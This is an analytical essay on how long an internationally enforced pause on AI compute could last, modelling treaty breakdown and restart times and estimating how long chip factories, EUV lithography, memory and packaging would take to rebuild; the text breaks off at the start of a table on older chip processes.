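# How long a compute-based pause in AI development can last: rebuilding time, breakdown and covert projects

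## What a compute-based pause stops and what it leaves in place

A compute-based pause is an agreed halt or slowdown of artificial intelligence (AI) development that governments enforce by controlling the chips, chip factories and data centres it depends on. "Compute" means computing power, whether developers use it to train AI systems, run them or do experiments. Most people who propose such a pause want more time because they expect AI companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, before anyone knows how to keep it under control.

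How much time a pause gains depends on how long the parties keep to it, how quickly a race could restart afterwards, and whether somebody cheats and builds superintelligence first. Much of that depends on what happens to the hardware during the pause. The current argument about the hardware dates from July 2026, when the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, its plan for a slowdown. In this year-by-year scenario, the United States and China strike a deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Under Plan A, the course the group recommends, the world's stock of AI chips grows enormously while each side inspects the other. One early critic asked why governments serious enough to sign such a deal could not simply destroy the chips and the factories.

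### Why chips rather than ideas

Developers get more capable AI by using more compute or by finding better algorithms, the methods by which a system learns and runs. An algorithm is information, and nobody can take a published one back. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's leading systems, in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects with a location and a buyer. They draw power and give off heat, and very few companies can make them.

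Only a few companies carry out the key steps in making an AI chip such as Nvidia's widely used H100. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light of very short wavelength. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, uses these machines to print the processor onto silicon wafers. One of three large memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, supplies high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that send data to the processor fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. A packaging plant, usually also TSMC's, mounts the processor and memory side by side on one base so that they work as a unit. A server maker installs these units, typically eight to a machine, along with ordinary processors and networking gear. An operator then installs thousands of servers in a data centre with heavy power lines and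 cooling plant, and connects them so that they can train one model together.

Counting this hardware requires a common unit because a new chip does the work of several old ones. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one H100, so a chip three times as fast counts as three. The H100 is still a suitable reference because chips of its generation supplied most of the computing power in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

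Training runs are measured in a different unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on two numbers. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, designed a "pause button" around such counts. They cite 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster as typical thresholds for regulators to step in. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. Ten thousand H100s working at 40 per cent of peak would perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month, and about a hundred thousand at peak would reach the cluster threshold.

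Limits of this sort go stale. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, which the field calls algorithmic progress, and the quantity that matters for what a developer can build is the product:

effective compute = physical compute × gain from algorithmic progress

If methods become ten times as efficient, a company can train under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP what would earlier have taken 10²⁶. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge this and want an expert panel to revise the cap regularly, guided by broad capability tests. When a model matches the old state of the art on less compute, the panel would adjust the cap. This works until the cap gets very small. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says that it stops working when academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system.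 After that, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and a deal between governments that distrust each other breaks down.

Until then, finding the chips looks feasible, though not quite as feasible as the plan's supporters hope. According to Alexander, only a handful of companies, such as Nvidia and China's Huawei, can design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. All of these are in the United States, China or countries that one of the two can pressure, so the two governments can order the companies to sell only to licensed buyers and send inspectors to monitor them. Most chips already sold are in data centres too large and power-hungry to hide, and many of the rest can be traced through sales records. The AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips this way.

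Chip smuggling gives some reason to doubt the last few points of that percentage. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of breaches of American export controls, estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Smuggled chips may well sit in large buildings that satellites can photograph, but inspectors could not trace them through sales records, and their number is very uncertain.

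A compute-based pause stops large training runs and experiments that need large clusters. Even with perfect control of the hardware, it leaves in place published papers, the people who wrote them, copies of finished models, and ordinary computers in homes and universities. How much this matters depends on how far research can get without large clusters, which people disagree about. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one person thought researchers would probably find a learning algorithm efficient enough to reach superhuman ability on modest hardware, and wanted legal penalties for spreading such knowledge. Another held that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, in which case limiting chips would slow that progress too. Neither offered data, but a compute-based pause can last long only if the second view is at least roughly right.

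### Three designs

Under Plan A the chip industry keeps running. The two governments first take joint control of new chips, then locate existing ones, and then move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect. Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment this requires is one to two years away. Existing companies keep training and selling models in these centres, under a capability limit that both governments raise at the same rate.

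Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario with five others, set out the principles in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He wants to gain time by prohibiting AI systems from rapidly improving their successors, make companies publish their research methods, let many companies and countries catch up, and keep the progress reversible. Under the plan, everyone would stop around the mid-2030s at AI on the level of the best human experts and set large numbers of these systems to work on safety.

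This design lets a vast stock of hardware build up, usually called a compute overhang. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, calculates from the scenario's growth rates that compute rises about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and about a hundredfold again by 2040. If the deal then fails, all of that compute is available at once for a race.

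Plan S, an alternative in the same publication, is a shutdown of frontier AI work by agreement. Companies stop training more capable models, and the chips stay where they are. One of the scenario's authors has said that the version he finds most attractive halts progress for at least three to five years and then resumes it much more slowly than Plan A would. The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but regards Plan S as a serious proposal, and someone replying from its side in the online discussion acknowledged that Plan S "might even be better".

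*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft of roughly this type of treaty, with commentary. It acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe possible tools: chips with a built-in limit on computation, chips that run only with a licence, and a global register of who holds which chips. They say that not all of these are ready for use, and that the changes to the chips are the least ready.

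Dismantling goes further than Plan S. Its best-known statement so far is a July 2026 comment in the same online discussion. The commenter proposed that China and the American allies destroy a large part of the existing chips, the factories, the most advanced EUV machines and the equipment for building those machines, and then disperse the companies' teams so that their institutional knowledge is lost too. The commenter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic research by more than a factor of two, but was far more confident that a government could guard a factory site.

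This led the commenter to expect that, even if the deal collapsed and everyone went at full speed, rebuilding the supply chain and training cutting-edge AI again would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate a new deal. That claim started the present debate. The estimate covers restart time, the whole interval from the deal's breakdown to the AI that the pause held back, so it includes research and training as well as construction. The commenter gave no calculation, and the estimate needs to be tested against how long each link in the chain took to build the first time.

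People also disagree about how much of the chip industry would have to be dismantled. The commenter thought that dismantling would have little effect outside AI, while a reply from the scenario's side imagined a 2040 in which people "have learned to live without computers". These views differ so much because the most advanced factories also make processors for phones and laptops. A still broader proposal would retire the older deep-ultraviolet lithography machines as well, which its proposer expects to push chip technology back to about the level of 2005.

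### What each design allows people to undo

The three designs differ in what is reversible. Kokotajlo thinks progress should be. If the deal fails, the two countries destroy the data centres they have built since signing it, and a new race starts from about the old position. In the other two designs, someone might reverse the pause itself.

Plan A gives each country a way to disable the other's new data centres. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China builds its own in Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. In principle, a government can stop its rival's machines by withholding these messages, and then bomb the buildings without hitting either country's homeland.

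Forethought doubts that this would go fast enough. Detecting a breach might take days, a cheat could have disabled the shutdown mechanism in advance, and with that much compute a few days might be all the cheat needs. The injured party might also decline to act, since retaliation would cost it its own data centres. The factories and robots would have to go too, which by the 2030s of the scenario means most of the physical economy. I would add nothing to

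 that list except what the destruction would spare.

Each country keeps compute in "cold storage" at roughly its level before the deal. The United States holds 80 per cent of this stored compute and China 8 per cent. In the scenario, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040, before any destruction, and China has 20 per cent. Carrying out the threat of destruction would therefore increase the American advantage from less than two to one to ten to one, which gives Beijing a reason to hesitate. Bombs could not destroy a decade of published algorithms or whatever Chinese engineers have learned about making chips.

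Under Plan S, any government with data centres can undo the pause alone by withdrawing and switching the machines back on. Nobody has to rebuild anything, so the only remaining delay is the time needed for research and training, plus the time to get past licence locks if the chips have them. Undoing the pause would slowly become harder as the chips aged. IFP estimates that a generation of AI chips is used to train frontier models for about four years, so a long shutdown in which the factories made no replacements would leave a much weaker stock, though the factories would still be there to renew it.

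After dismantling, any government that wants to restart has to rebuild first, and if the commenter's range is right, that takes longer than most political leaders stay in office. Everyone faces the same delay, even if the safety problem has been solved and the world wants its AI back. The barrier is only partial, because the proposal was to destroy a large part of the chips, not all of them, and dispersed engineers can regroup if a state pays them to.

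Forethought favours a fourth arrangement, in which governments ban new chip factories and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better software. One reason is that governments could change their minds later and build. But governments that started with Plan A and later wanted to switch would have to tear down enormously valuable property, and Forethought expects them to be reluctant to do so.

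### Where governments stand

As of early October 2026, no government has adopted any of these designs, and no treaty limits how much compute an AI developer may use. The European Union's AI Act has a FLOP threshold, but crossing it brings closer scrutiny, not a halt. American export controls restrict which chips reach China, and Epoch AI's smuggling figures show how far buyers have evaded them. Talks between Washington and Beijing are not a binding limit, and neither is a company's decision to suspend its own training runs, since either party can end them at will and all the chips remain in place. When the scenario came out, Axios' *First look* described the obstacles its authors faced: a gridlocked Congress, an administration that had only just accepted the idea of AI safety, and tension with China. The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo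 now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

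## How to calculate the length of a pause

A pause delays dangerous AI twice over, first while the agreement holds and again during the restart. With R for the restart time, the total delay is:

delay = years the agreement holds + R

The worked examples use restart times of 1, 5 and 15 years. One year roughly fits a shutdown that leaves the chips in their data centres, and 15 is the middle of the range given by the commenter who proposed dismantling. The results are an illustration, not a forecast, because the inputs are guesses, some much better than others.

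### One agreement and one restart

The simplest assumption about breakdown is that an agreement still in force runs the same risk of ending in every year, however old it is. Call this breakdown rate h. The chance that the agreement survives for t years is then

P(t) = exp(−ht)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. One of the authors of *AI 2040* puts the chance of breakdown or serious decay within ten years at about 50 per cent. Setting exp(−10h) equal to 0.5 gives h = 0.069, a risk of just under 7 per cent in any one year.

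The mean life of such an agreement is 1/h, or 14.4 years. This is longer than ten years because a minority of agreements last very long: one in four survives 20 years, and one in eight survives 30. Adding the restart time gives the mean delay:

mean delay = 1/h + R

For restart times (R) of 1, 5 and 15 years, this comes to 15.4, 19.4 and 29.4 years. In this calculation, each extra year of restart time adds one year to the total. Destroying the chip industry instead of switching off the data centres therefore adds 14 years, but only once.

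### When a new agreement interrupts the restart

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, the commenter who proposed dismantling was also counting on a new deal during the restart. This second agreement would hold for some years, and if it failed too, everybody would have to start rebuilding again.

Suppose that new agreements arise at a constant rate of r per year during the race to rebuild. Suppose also that under each one the parties destroy whatever they have rebuilt, so the next restart again takes the full R years. Let E be the mean delay, counted from the day an agreement comes into force.

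1. The agreement lasts 1/h years on average.
2. The restart follows. It runs for R years if no new agreement arises, and stops early if one does, so its mean length is (1 − exp(−rR))/r.
3. With probability 1 − exp(−rR), a new agreement arises in time. The parties are then back where they began, with a mean of E years still to go.

Together these give

E = 1/h + (1 − exp(−rR))/r + (1 − exp(−rR)) × E

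Collecting the terms in E on the left leaves exp(−rR) × E there. Multiplying both sides by exp(rR) gives

E = exp(rR)/h + (exp(rR) − 1)/r

If r = 0.1, which means about a one-in-ten chance of a new deal in each year of the race, E is about 17 years for R = 1, 30 years for R = 5 and 99 years for R = 15.

A long restart multiplies the delay because somebody has to get through R years in a row without a new deal. The chance of that is exp(−rR), or 90 per cent for a one-year restart, 61 per cent for five years and 22 per cent for fifteen. At 22 per cent, it takes four or five attempts on average, and each follows an agreement that lasts 14.4 years on average. An extra year of restart time also adds more to the mean delay when the restart is already long. It adds about 2.7 years when R is 1 and about 11 years when R is 15.

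Only about 65 of those 99 years are spent paused under an agreement. In the other 35 or so, governments are rebuilding chip factories as fast as they can, and this produces no AI only because a new agreement stops them each time.

The large numbers depend almost entirely on r, as the mean delay in years for other values shows:

| Rate of new agreements, r | R = 1 | R = 5 | R = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
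| 0 (never) | 15.4 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| 0.02 | 15.7 | 21.2 | 37.0 |
| 0.05 | 16.2 | 24.2 | 52.9 |
| 0.1 | 17.0 | 30.3 | 99.5 |
| 0.2 | 18.7 | 47.8 | 385 |

Nobody has measured r, because no pause has happened yet. If r is 0.02, dismantling is only slightly better than simple addition suggests. If r is 0.2, the formula gives nearly four centuries, which is not credible.

Using the average value of r also gives the wrong mean delay when r is uncertain. If r is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the mean delay for R = 15 is 207 years, about twice the figure for r = 0.1, even though the mean is 29 years in one of the two cases.

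The reason for a breakdown probably matters a lot. A deal that lapsed after a change of government might come back at the next election. If it ended in a war, or because one side was caught cheating, r could be close to zero for a decade, and the long restart would then add only its own 15 years of delay. Someone replying to the commenter argued that the United States and China could each gain power by building AI somewhat beyond whatever limit they had agreed, however low they set it. If so, the temptation that ended the first agreement would also make a second one harder to reach. The commenter was more hopeful, and thought the great powers might become as friendly over a hundred years as France and Germany are now.

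### Testing the assumptions

The assumption of a full reset matters nearly as much as r. Suppose that a new agreement only halts construction and leaves the half-built factories standing. The race then needs R years of work in total, however often a deal interrupts it. New deals interrupt it rR times on average, each adding 1/h years, so the mean delay becomes

E = (1 + rR)/h + R

With r = 0.1 this gives 16.9, 26.6 and 51.1 years. For the longest restart, the mean falls by nearly half, and it no longer grows exponentially. So the renewal argument depends on governments destroying the industry a second time, after seeing the first destruction fail to last. Even then, the engineers who had just rebuilt it would know how to rebuild it faster.

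Better algorithms also shorten later restarts. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten account of a debate about pausing AI, describes a forecasting tool that Scott Alexander tried in 2023. The tool put the arrival of transformative AI in 2040, and its strictest limits on everyone's compute delayed that only to 2070. Most people in the debate expected any pause to be temporary, since training would one day need only ordinary hardware. The forecast is old and the 30-year maximum is only one model's output, but the result suggests a limit on delay that the renewal formula leaves out. A pause can last a century only if algorithms barely improve in that time or governments also control ordinary computers.

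A constant breakdown rate, h, is convenient, but there are arguments that the rate rises or falls as an agreement ages. In the same debate, Matthew Barnett pointed to moratoria that began as temporary and then stayed in place, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests. If agreements become entrenched in this way, h falls with age.

Uncertainty about h has a similar effect. If half of all possible agreements are sturdy (h = 0.02) and half are flimsy (h = 0.17), the chance of breakdown within ten years is still 50 per cent, but the mean life is 28 years instead of 14.4. If h instead starts at zero and rises steadily, with the same chance of breakdown within ten years, the mean life is only 10.6 years. A forecast of a 50 per cent chance of breakdown within ten years is therefore consistent with mean lives from 10.6 to 28 years.

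*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a specific reason to expect the risk to rise. In its economic model, two countries freeze their AI at its current level while their compute keeps doubling every six months. The follower is six months behind. About four-fifths of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this contribution disappears as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stood still. After a one-year pause, the extra compute would cut this to 8.6 months, and after a two-year pause to 5.7 months.

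Each side therefore has less and less time to notice cheating and respond, and has to pay for closer monitoring to deter it. A country will pay no more than it gains from the pause. With Gan's numbers, the cost of sufficient monitoring exceeds the gain in month 18.9. Halving the price of monitoring delays this to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. A commitment by both sides to match each other's safety research would move the date to month 25.5.

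These dates are unreliable as predictions because Gan assumes the payoffs and acknowledges that no evidence guides the model's values for survival and strategic control. Even with just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. The mechanism is more useful than the dates. In the model, time runs out because compute grows, so if the parties stopped adding chips, the follower's catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause.

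That also undermines the assumption that h and R are independent. A design that lets hardware pile up makes the restart short, and on Gan's account it also makes the agreement more fragile over the years. Dismantling makes the restart long, but it might also make the agreement more fragile, because its cost to industry and investors would give politicians a strong reason to leave. That effect would have to be extreme for dismantling to produce less delay than a shutdown. Without any renewal, dismantling with R = 15 still produces more delay than a shutdown with R = 1 unless the dismantling deal collapses within about five months on average.

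Getting the deal signed is the harder part. The expected delay is 15.4 years for a shutdown and 29.4 years for a dismantling treaty, before adjusting for how likely governments are to sign each. If they are only half as likely to sign the dismantling treaty, the expected delays are about equal. The calculation also leaves out covert projects, which could end the delay while the agreement is still in force.

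The delay can differ widely from its mean. Without renewal, the median delay is 10 + R, or 11, 15 and 25 years, each about four years below the mean. With r = 0.1, the medians are about 12, 22 and 73 years. For R = 15 and r = 0.1, the mean is 99 years, but the delay will probably be shorter than that. It has a one in ten chance of being shorter than 23 years and a one in ten chance of being longer than 210. In 22 per cent of cases, the first breakdown is also the last because no new deal comes in time.

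### How long a pause should last

Most published models of timing calculate how long it would be best to wait. They assume that somebody can wait that long, and don't calculate how long a pause can last.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) is an early example. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can. Waiting to build it exposes humanity to other dangers, such as war or engineered pandemics, but gives safety research time to reduce the risk from the AI itself. The best time to build AGI is when another year of research would reduce the AI risk by no more than the risk that a year of waiting adds. Binder was surprised by how easily the model justified accepting a risk of a few per cent.

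Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies the same trade-off to the people alive today. The philosopher assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by curing disease and ageing. That makes the yearly risk of death m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the chance that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and shrinks at a rate of s per year as safety research advances, the launch date that maximises expected years of life is

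t* = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)]

When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. Suppose the initial risk is 50 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth each year. The best wait under the formula is then 9.4 years, and the launch still carries a 19 per cent chance that everyone dies. If research halves the risk every year, the best wait is 3.9 years. If research cuts the risk by only 2 per cent a year, the best wait is zero, because other causes would kill people faster than the research would save them.

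Bostrom's richer versions of his model allow for faster safety research once researchers can study the actual system. In these versions, the best policy is usually to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

Bostrom's answer depends heavily on counting only existing people. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that this choice assumes the conclusion: if humanity should gamble almost anything on long life for the present generation, and only AI can provide it, then humanity should gamble on AI. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this view as a whole and was working out what one part of ethics implies. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless read the paper as a case for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The commenter who proposed dismantling would welcome a delay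 of 99 years, but on Bostrom's assumptions it would be a disaster, since nearly everyone now alive would die before it ended.

Bostrom's formulas include neither a breakdown rate nor a restart time. He lists ways a pause could go wrong, including cheating, a compute overhang, and a temporary halt that becomes a permanent ban, but leaves them out of his calculations.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) comes closer to the practical problem by setting a deadline. It calculates the shortest pause that keeps the risk in every later month below a fixed ceiling. Each later stage of development requires a pause equal to the logarithm of the factor by which the risk would exceed the ceiling, divided by the protection each month of research provides at that stage. The developer must pause for the longest of these times. The pause must also begin before the risk exceeds the ceiling and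 end before a rival catches up.

The two kinds of model can be combined to estimate how likely an agreement is to produce a long enough delay. For a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth a year, Bostrom's formula gives a recommended pause of 9.4 years. If restarting takes one year, an agreement with h = 0.069 and no renewal has to hold for 8.4 years, and the chance of that is 56 per cent. If restarting takes five years, the chance of a long enough delay is 74 per cent. If it takes 15 years, the delay is certain to be long enough even if the agreement collapses on the first day, though Bostrom would count the extra years as harmful. The calculation assumes that safety research goes on as well during a race to rebuild as it does under an agreement, which is doubtful.

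## How long chip factories and their machines take to rebuild

Much of the 15-year restart time in the worked examples can be checked. Companies build chip factories, or fabs, all over the world, and there are dated records of their construction. ASML reports how many lithography machines it ships each year. There are also a few well-documented cases of people losing a manufacturing skill and having to recover it.

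On this evidence, rebuilding would take two to four years if only the factories were destroyed, and perhaps five to eight if the companies that equip them were destroyed too. If the engineers had also scattered, ten years or more is plausible, but that estimate rests on analogies. These figures cover the time from the decision to rebuild until a plant makes AI chips in quantity, so data centres, research and training would take additional time. They also assume that nobody can fall back on older factories, an assumption that matters more than any of the construction times.

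### If only the factories go

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) used an industry database to time 635 new fabs between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan was quickest at 584 days, followed by South Korea (620) and Taiwan (654), while China averaged 701 and the Americas 736. Very large plants, which can start at least 100,000 wafers a month, took about as long as the rest, averaging 655 days in China, where most of them were built, and 731 in Taiwan.

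A rebuilding government would need somewhat longer than this, because VerWey left out permits and counted only the time to first production, which comes well before a plant runs at full volume. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* reports that the US president's science advisers found that permits for a large fab can take 12 to 18 months. Governments in a race would presumably waive most of that. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports that Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, puts the total at about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Exyte attributes the difference to permits and to American sites not working round the clock, both of which a determined government could change.

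TSMC's first plant in Arizona, an advanced fab, took four and a half years to go from announcement to volume production, about three and a half of them after construction began. TSMC (2020) announced the plant in May 2020, planning to start construction in 2021 and production in 2024. Work was under way by the beginning of June 2021, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC starts construction of 5nm chip plant in Arizona* (2021). In 2023 the company moved the production date to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, and NIST, the US agency that runs the chip subsidy programme, later gave the first half of 2025 as the target for volume output. TSMC reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024, with yields (the share of chips that work) comparable to those in Taiwan. Throughout the project it had its own engineers, a process it already ran at home and a full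 set of working suppliers.

The second Arizona plant is taking longer. TSMC had started construction by December 2022 and expected production in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). The date later slipped to 2028, but in January 2026 TSMC moved it up to the second half of 2027 because American customers were pressing for chips, as Focus Taiwan reported. By then TSMC had finished the building and planned to install the machines during 2026, according to AZ Big Media's *Record profits prompt TSMC to accelerate Arizona production schedule*. Even in an exceptionally strong market, pressure from customers saved only between a few months and a year.

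Leaving the empty buildings standing might save less rebuilding time than one would expect. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on how governments could hold back chip progress, mentions Intel's Fab 42 in Arizona. Intel began building it in 2011, abandoned it in January 2014 after spending about a billion dollars on construction, resumed work in 2017 and had it fully running in 2020. Intel was in no particular hurry, so a government that was would probably need less than three years.

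If the toolmakers are intact, the first plant would probably take about two to four years to build. It would take closer to two years in East Asia with permits waived, and closer to four in a country with few experienced builders.

A race could resume before the whole chip industry recovered. TSMC planned 20,000 wafers a month for its first Arizona plant, and a wafer has room for about 63 processors the size of the H100's. If 40 of them work, the plant would make 800,000 H100-equivalents a month. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents of compute in total at the end of 2025. One such plant would match that in two and a half months, if the supply of memory and packaging kept up. The opening of the first plant therefore matters most, and the rest of the industry could recover much later without slowing the race by much.

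Damage short of demolition can set a chip factory back by months, which gives a lower bound on the time needed to rebuild a destroyed one. In March 2011 an earthquake stopped the Naka plant of Renesas, a Japanese company that makes chips for cars. Renesas restarted part of the plant in June and restored supply to its old level around the end of September, with a great deal of help from its customers. A fire there in March 2021 ruined about two dozen machines. Renesas resumed production within a month and was back at full capacity in about three. VerWey mentions the failure of the Texas power grid in February 2021, which shut factories belonging to Samsung, NXP and Infineon for several weeks and cost Samsung more than $270 million. In each case the building and most of the machines survived, and suppliers elsewhere could send replacements.

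Toolmakers may lose the ability to build their machines during a pause, even if no treaty restricts them. ASML made 38 per cent of its 2025 sales to two customers, according to its *Strategic report*. If governments closed the advanced fabs, its EUV orders would stop. ASML describes engineers with the right expertise as scarce and typically not available from other industries, and after a decade without orders many of them would have retired or found other work. Governments that wanted to keep a quick restart possible would have to pay ASML to keep making EUV machines while the fabs were closed.

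### If the toolmakers go as well

The EUV machine is the hardest part of the chain to replace. It sends droplets of molten tin through a vacuum, up to 60,000 a second in the newest commercial version. A laser hits each droplet with a weak pulse and then a much stronger one, which turns the tin into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The laser comes from TRUMPF, a German company whose amplifier raises a pulse from a few watts to 40 kilowatts. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror is made of more than 100 layers, according to ASML.

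ASML had about 5,100 suppliers in 2025, and many parts come from only one of them. Carl Zeiss SMT is the sole supplier of the optics, which limits how many machines ASML can produce. If Zeiss stopped for a prolonged period, ASML expects that it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Zeiss can build the optical columns at only two sites, Oberkochen and Wetzlar in Germany. According to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026), Zeiss broke ground on an extension at Oberkochen in 2022 and moved staff into the first finished building four years later. For ASML's newest type of machine, Zeiss spends months machining each mirror and then checks it in a purpose-built vacuum chamber that weighs more than 150 tons and has over 100,000 parts. TRUMPF (2025) says the next model of its laser has more than 450,000 parts and weighs over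 20 tons.

The AI boom is the closest thing to a test of how far money and urgency can speed this up. ASML's *Financial performance* lists 44 EUV machines sold in 2024 and 48 in 2025. In July 2026 ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 of the standard model that year, planned to add 30 per cent for 2027 and was studying another 30 per cent for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines and then 110, and ASML still expects demand to exceed supply in both years, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Customers wait more than a year for a machine. ASML is cutting the time from starting production to shipping from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, partly by testing less and using research space for production, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. heise online's *Lithography systems* attributes the gradual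 pace to ASML's dependence on suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf. So with nearly unlimited demand, an industry in full working order grows by a third to a half in a year.

A restart would need far fewer machines than that. A wafer made on a 5-nanometre process goes through an EUV machine about 14 times, so 20,000 wafers a month means 280,000 exposures. ASML's standard model handles up to 230 wafers an hour. At half that speed, it would manage about 84,000 exposures a month, so four machines would be enough. That is 6 per cent of the output ASML planned for 2026. If dismantlers overlooked four working machines, and there were still spare parts and people to run them, most of this obstacle would be gone.

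Suppose inspectors have found every machine and wrecked the ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf plants, but the drawings survive and the staff come back. The first chips then depend on a chain of steps:

1. Zeiss puts up new halls and rebuilds the equipment that polishes and measures the mirrors. The Oberkochen extension suggests two to four years, depending on the hurry.
2. Zeiss makes the first sets of optics, which takes about a year if the mirrors need months of machining each.
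3. ASML assembles the machines, ships them and installs them in a fab, which takes most of another year.
4. The fab's engineers tune the process until enough chips work, which takes one to two years. The fab itself can go up during the earlier steps.

That adds up to five to eight years. The estimate for polishing and measuring equipment is the least certain, because much of it is custom-made and nobody has published how long it would take to replace. A government might also shorten the rebuilding time by accepting worse machines. If each processed 20 wafers an hour, the same plant would need about 19 of them, which a state in a race might accept even though it would be commercially unworkable.

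EUV took longer to develop the first time. ASML's first prototype, in 2010, produced one watt of light, far too little for volume production, and the company shipped its first machine for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. High NA, a new version with finer resolution, took almost ten years before ASML delivered a machine to full specification in 2025, even though the company kept its suppliers and engineers. Rebuilding a known design should be quicker than developing either machine, because the engineers would already know how to solve the technical problems.

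### Memory and packaging

An H100 combines a processor with five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each made of eight memory chips, so every processor needs 40. The plant's 800,000 processors a month would need 32 million memory chips. If each memory chip measures about 110 square millimetres and 60 per cent of them work, making enough working chips would take about 90,000 wafers a month, more than four times as many as the processors take. A restart would therefore need a very large memory plant, or several ordinary ones, as well as a fairly small processor plant.

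Larger plants need not take longer to build, since the large ones VerWey studied took about as long as the others. Memory is also less dependent on EUV. Micron makes the memory chips for HBM3E, a recent generation, without it. In April 2024, SK Hynix, the leading supplier, announced an additional memory fab at its Cheongju site, and it opened the clean room about 18 months later. That doesn't include the time needed to start production, and the company already had the land, power and staff nearby.

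Learning to make the stacks well can take as long as building the factory. Workers have to cut thousands of vertical connections through each memory chip, and one bad layer ruins the whole stack. Samsung is the largest memory maker in the world, with decades of experience and no shortage of equipment, yet Korean newspapers reported in September 2025 that its 12-layer HBM3E had only just passed Nvidia's tests, about 18 months after Samsung finished developing it. Memory is scarce even without any destruction. TNW reported that the shortage was already pushing up the price of consumer electronics in July 2026, and according to Tom's Hardware, memory makers accounted for 46 per cent of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of that year.

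Packaging is easier to restore. The wiring that joins the processor to its memory is measured in micrometres, hundreds of times coarser than the finest parts of the processor, so older lithography machines can make it. TSMC has sold this type of packaging for more than a decade. It began building its sixth advanced packaging plant, at Zhunan in Taiwan, in 2020 and opened it in June 2023. When a shortage of packaging limited Nvidia's output in 2023, TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, said the company could meet about 80 per cent of customers' needs and expected extra capacity to ease the shortage in a year and a half. TSMC did add the capacity, though demand grew faster than he expected.

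An AI chip needs memory and advanced packaging as well as a processor, and each requires its own kind of plant. In January 2026, more than a year after its first Arizona plant reached volume production, TSMC was still seeking permits for its first advanced packaging plant there and had to rely on plants in Taiwan for that step. A government that wanted to make complete AI chips domestically would have to plan all three kinds of plant at once. If it did, the memory and packaging plants would be finished within the two to four years that the processor plant needs.

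### Falling back on older processes

A restart does not have to return to the processes that AI chips use now, although everything so far assumes that it does. Names such as 7, 14 or 28 nanometres label successive generations of chipmaking and no longer measure any particular part of the chip. The older the generation, the fewer circuits fit on a chip and the more power each calculation takes.

TSMC has published the gain it claims for each new process generation, and multiplying these gains gives the penalty for going back to an older one. TSMC's 16-nanometre process is comparable to other manufacturers' 14-nanometre processes. The H100 is made on a process in TSMC's 5-nanometre family, the baseline here. The last column shows the power that the chips alone would draw in a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s.

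| Process | Power for the same work | Chip area for the same circuits | Power for 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
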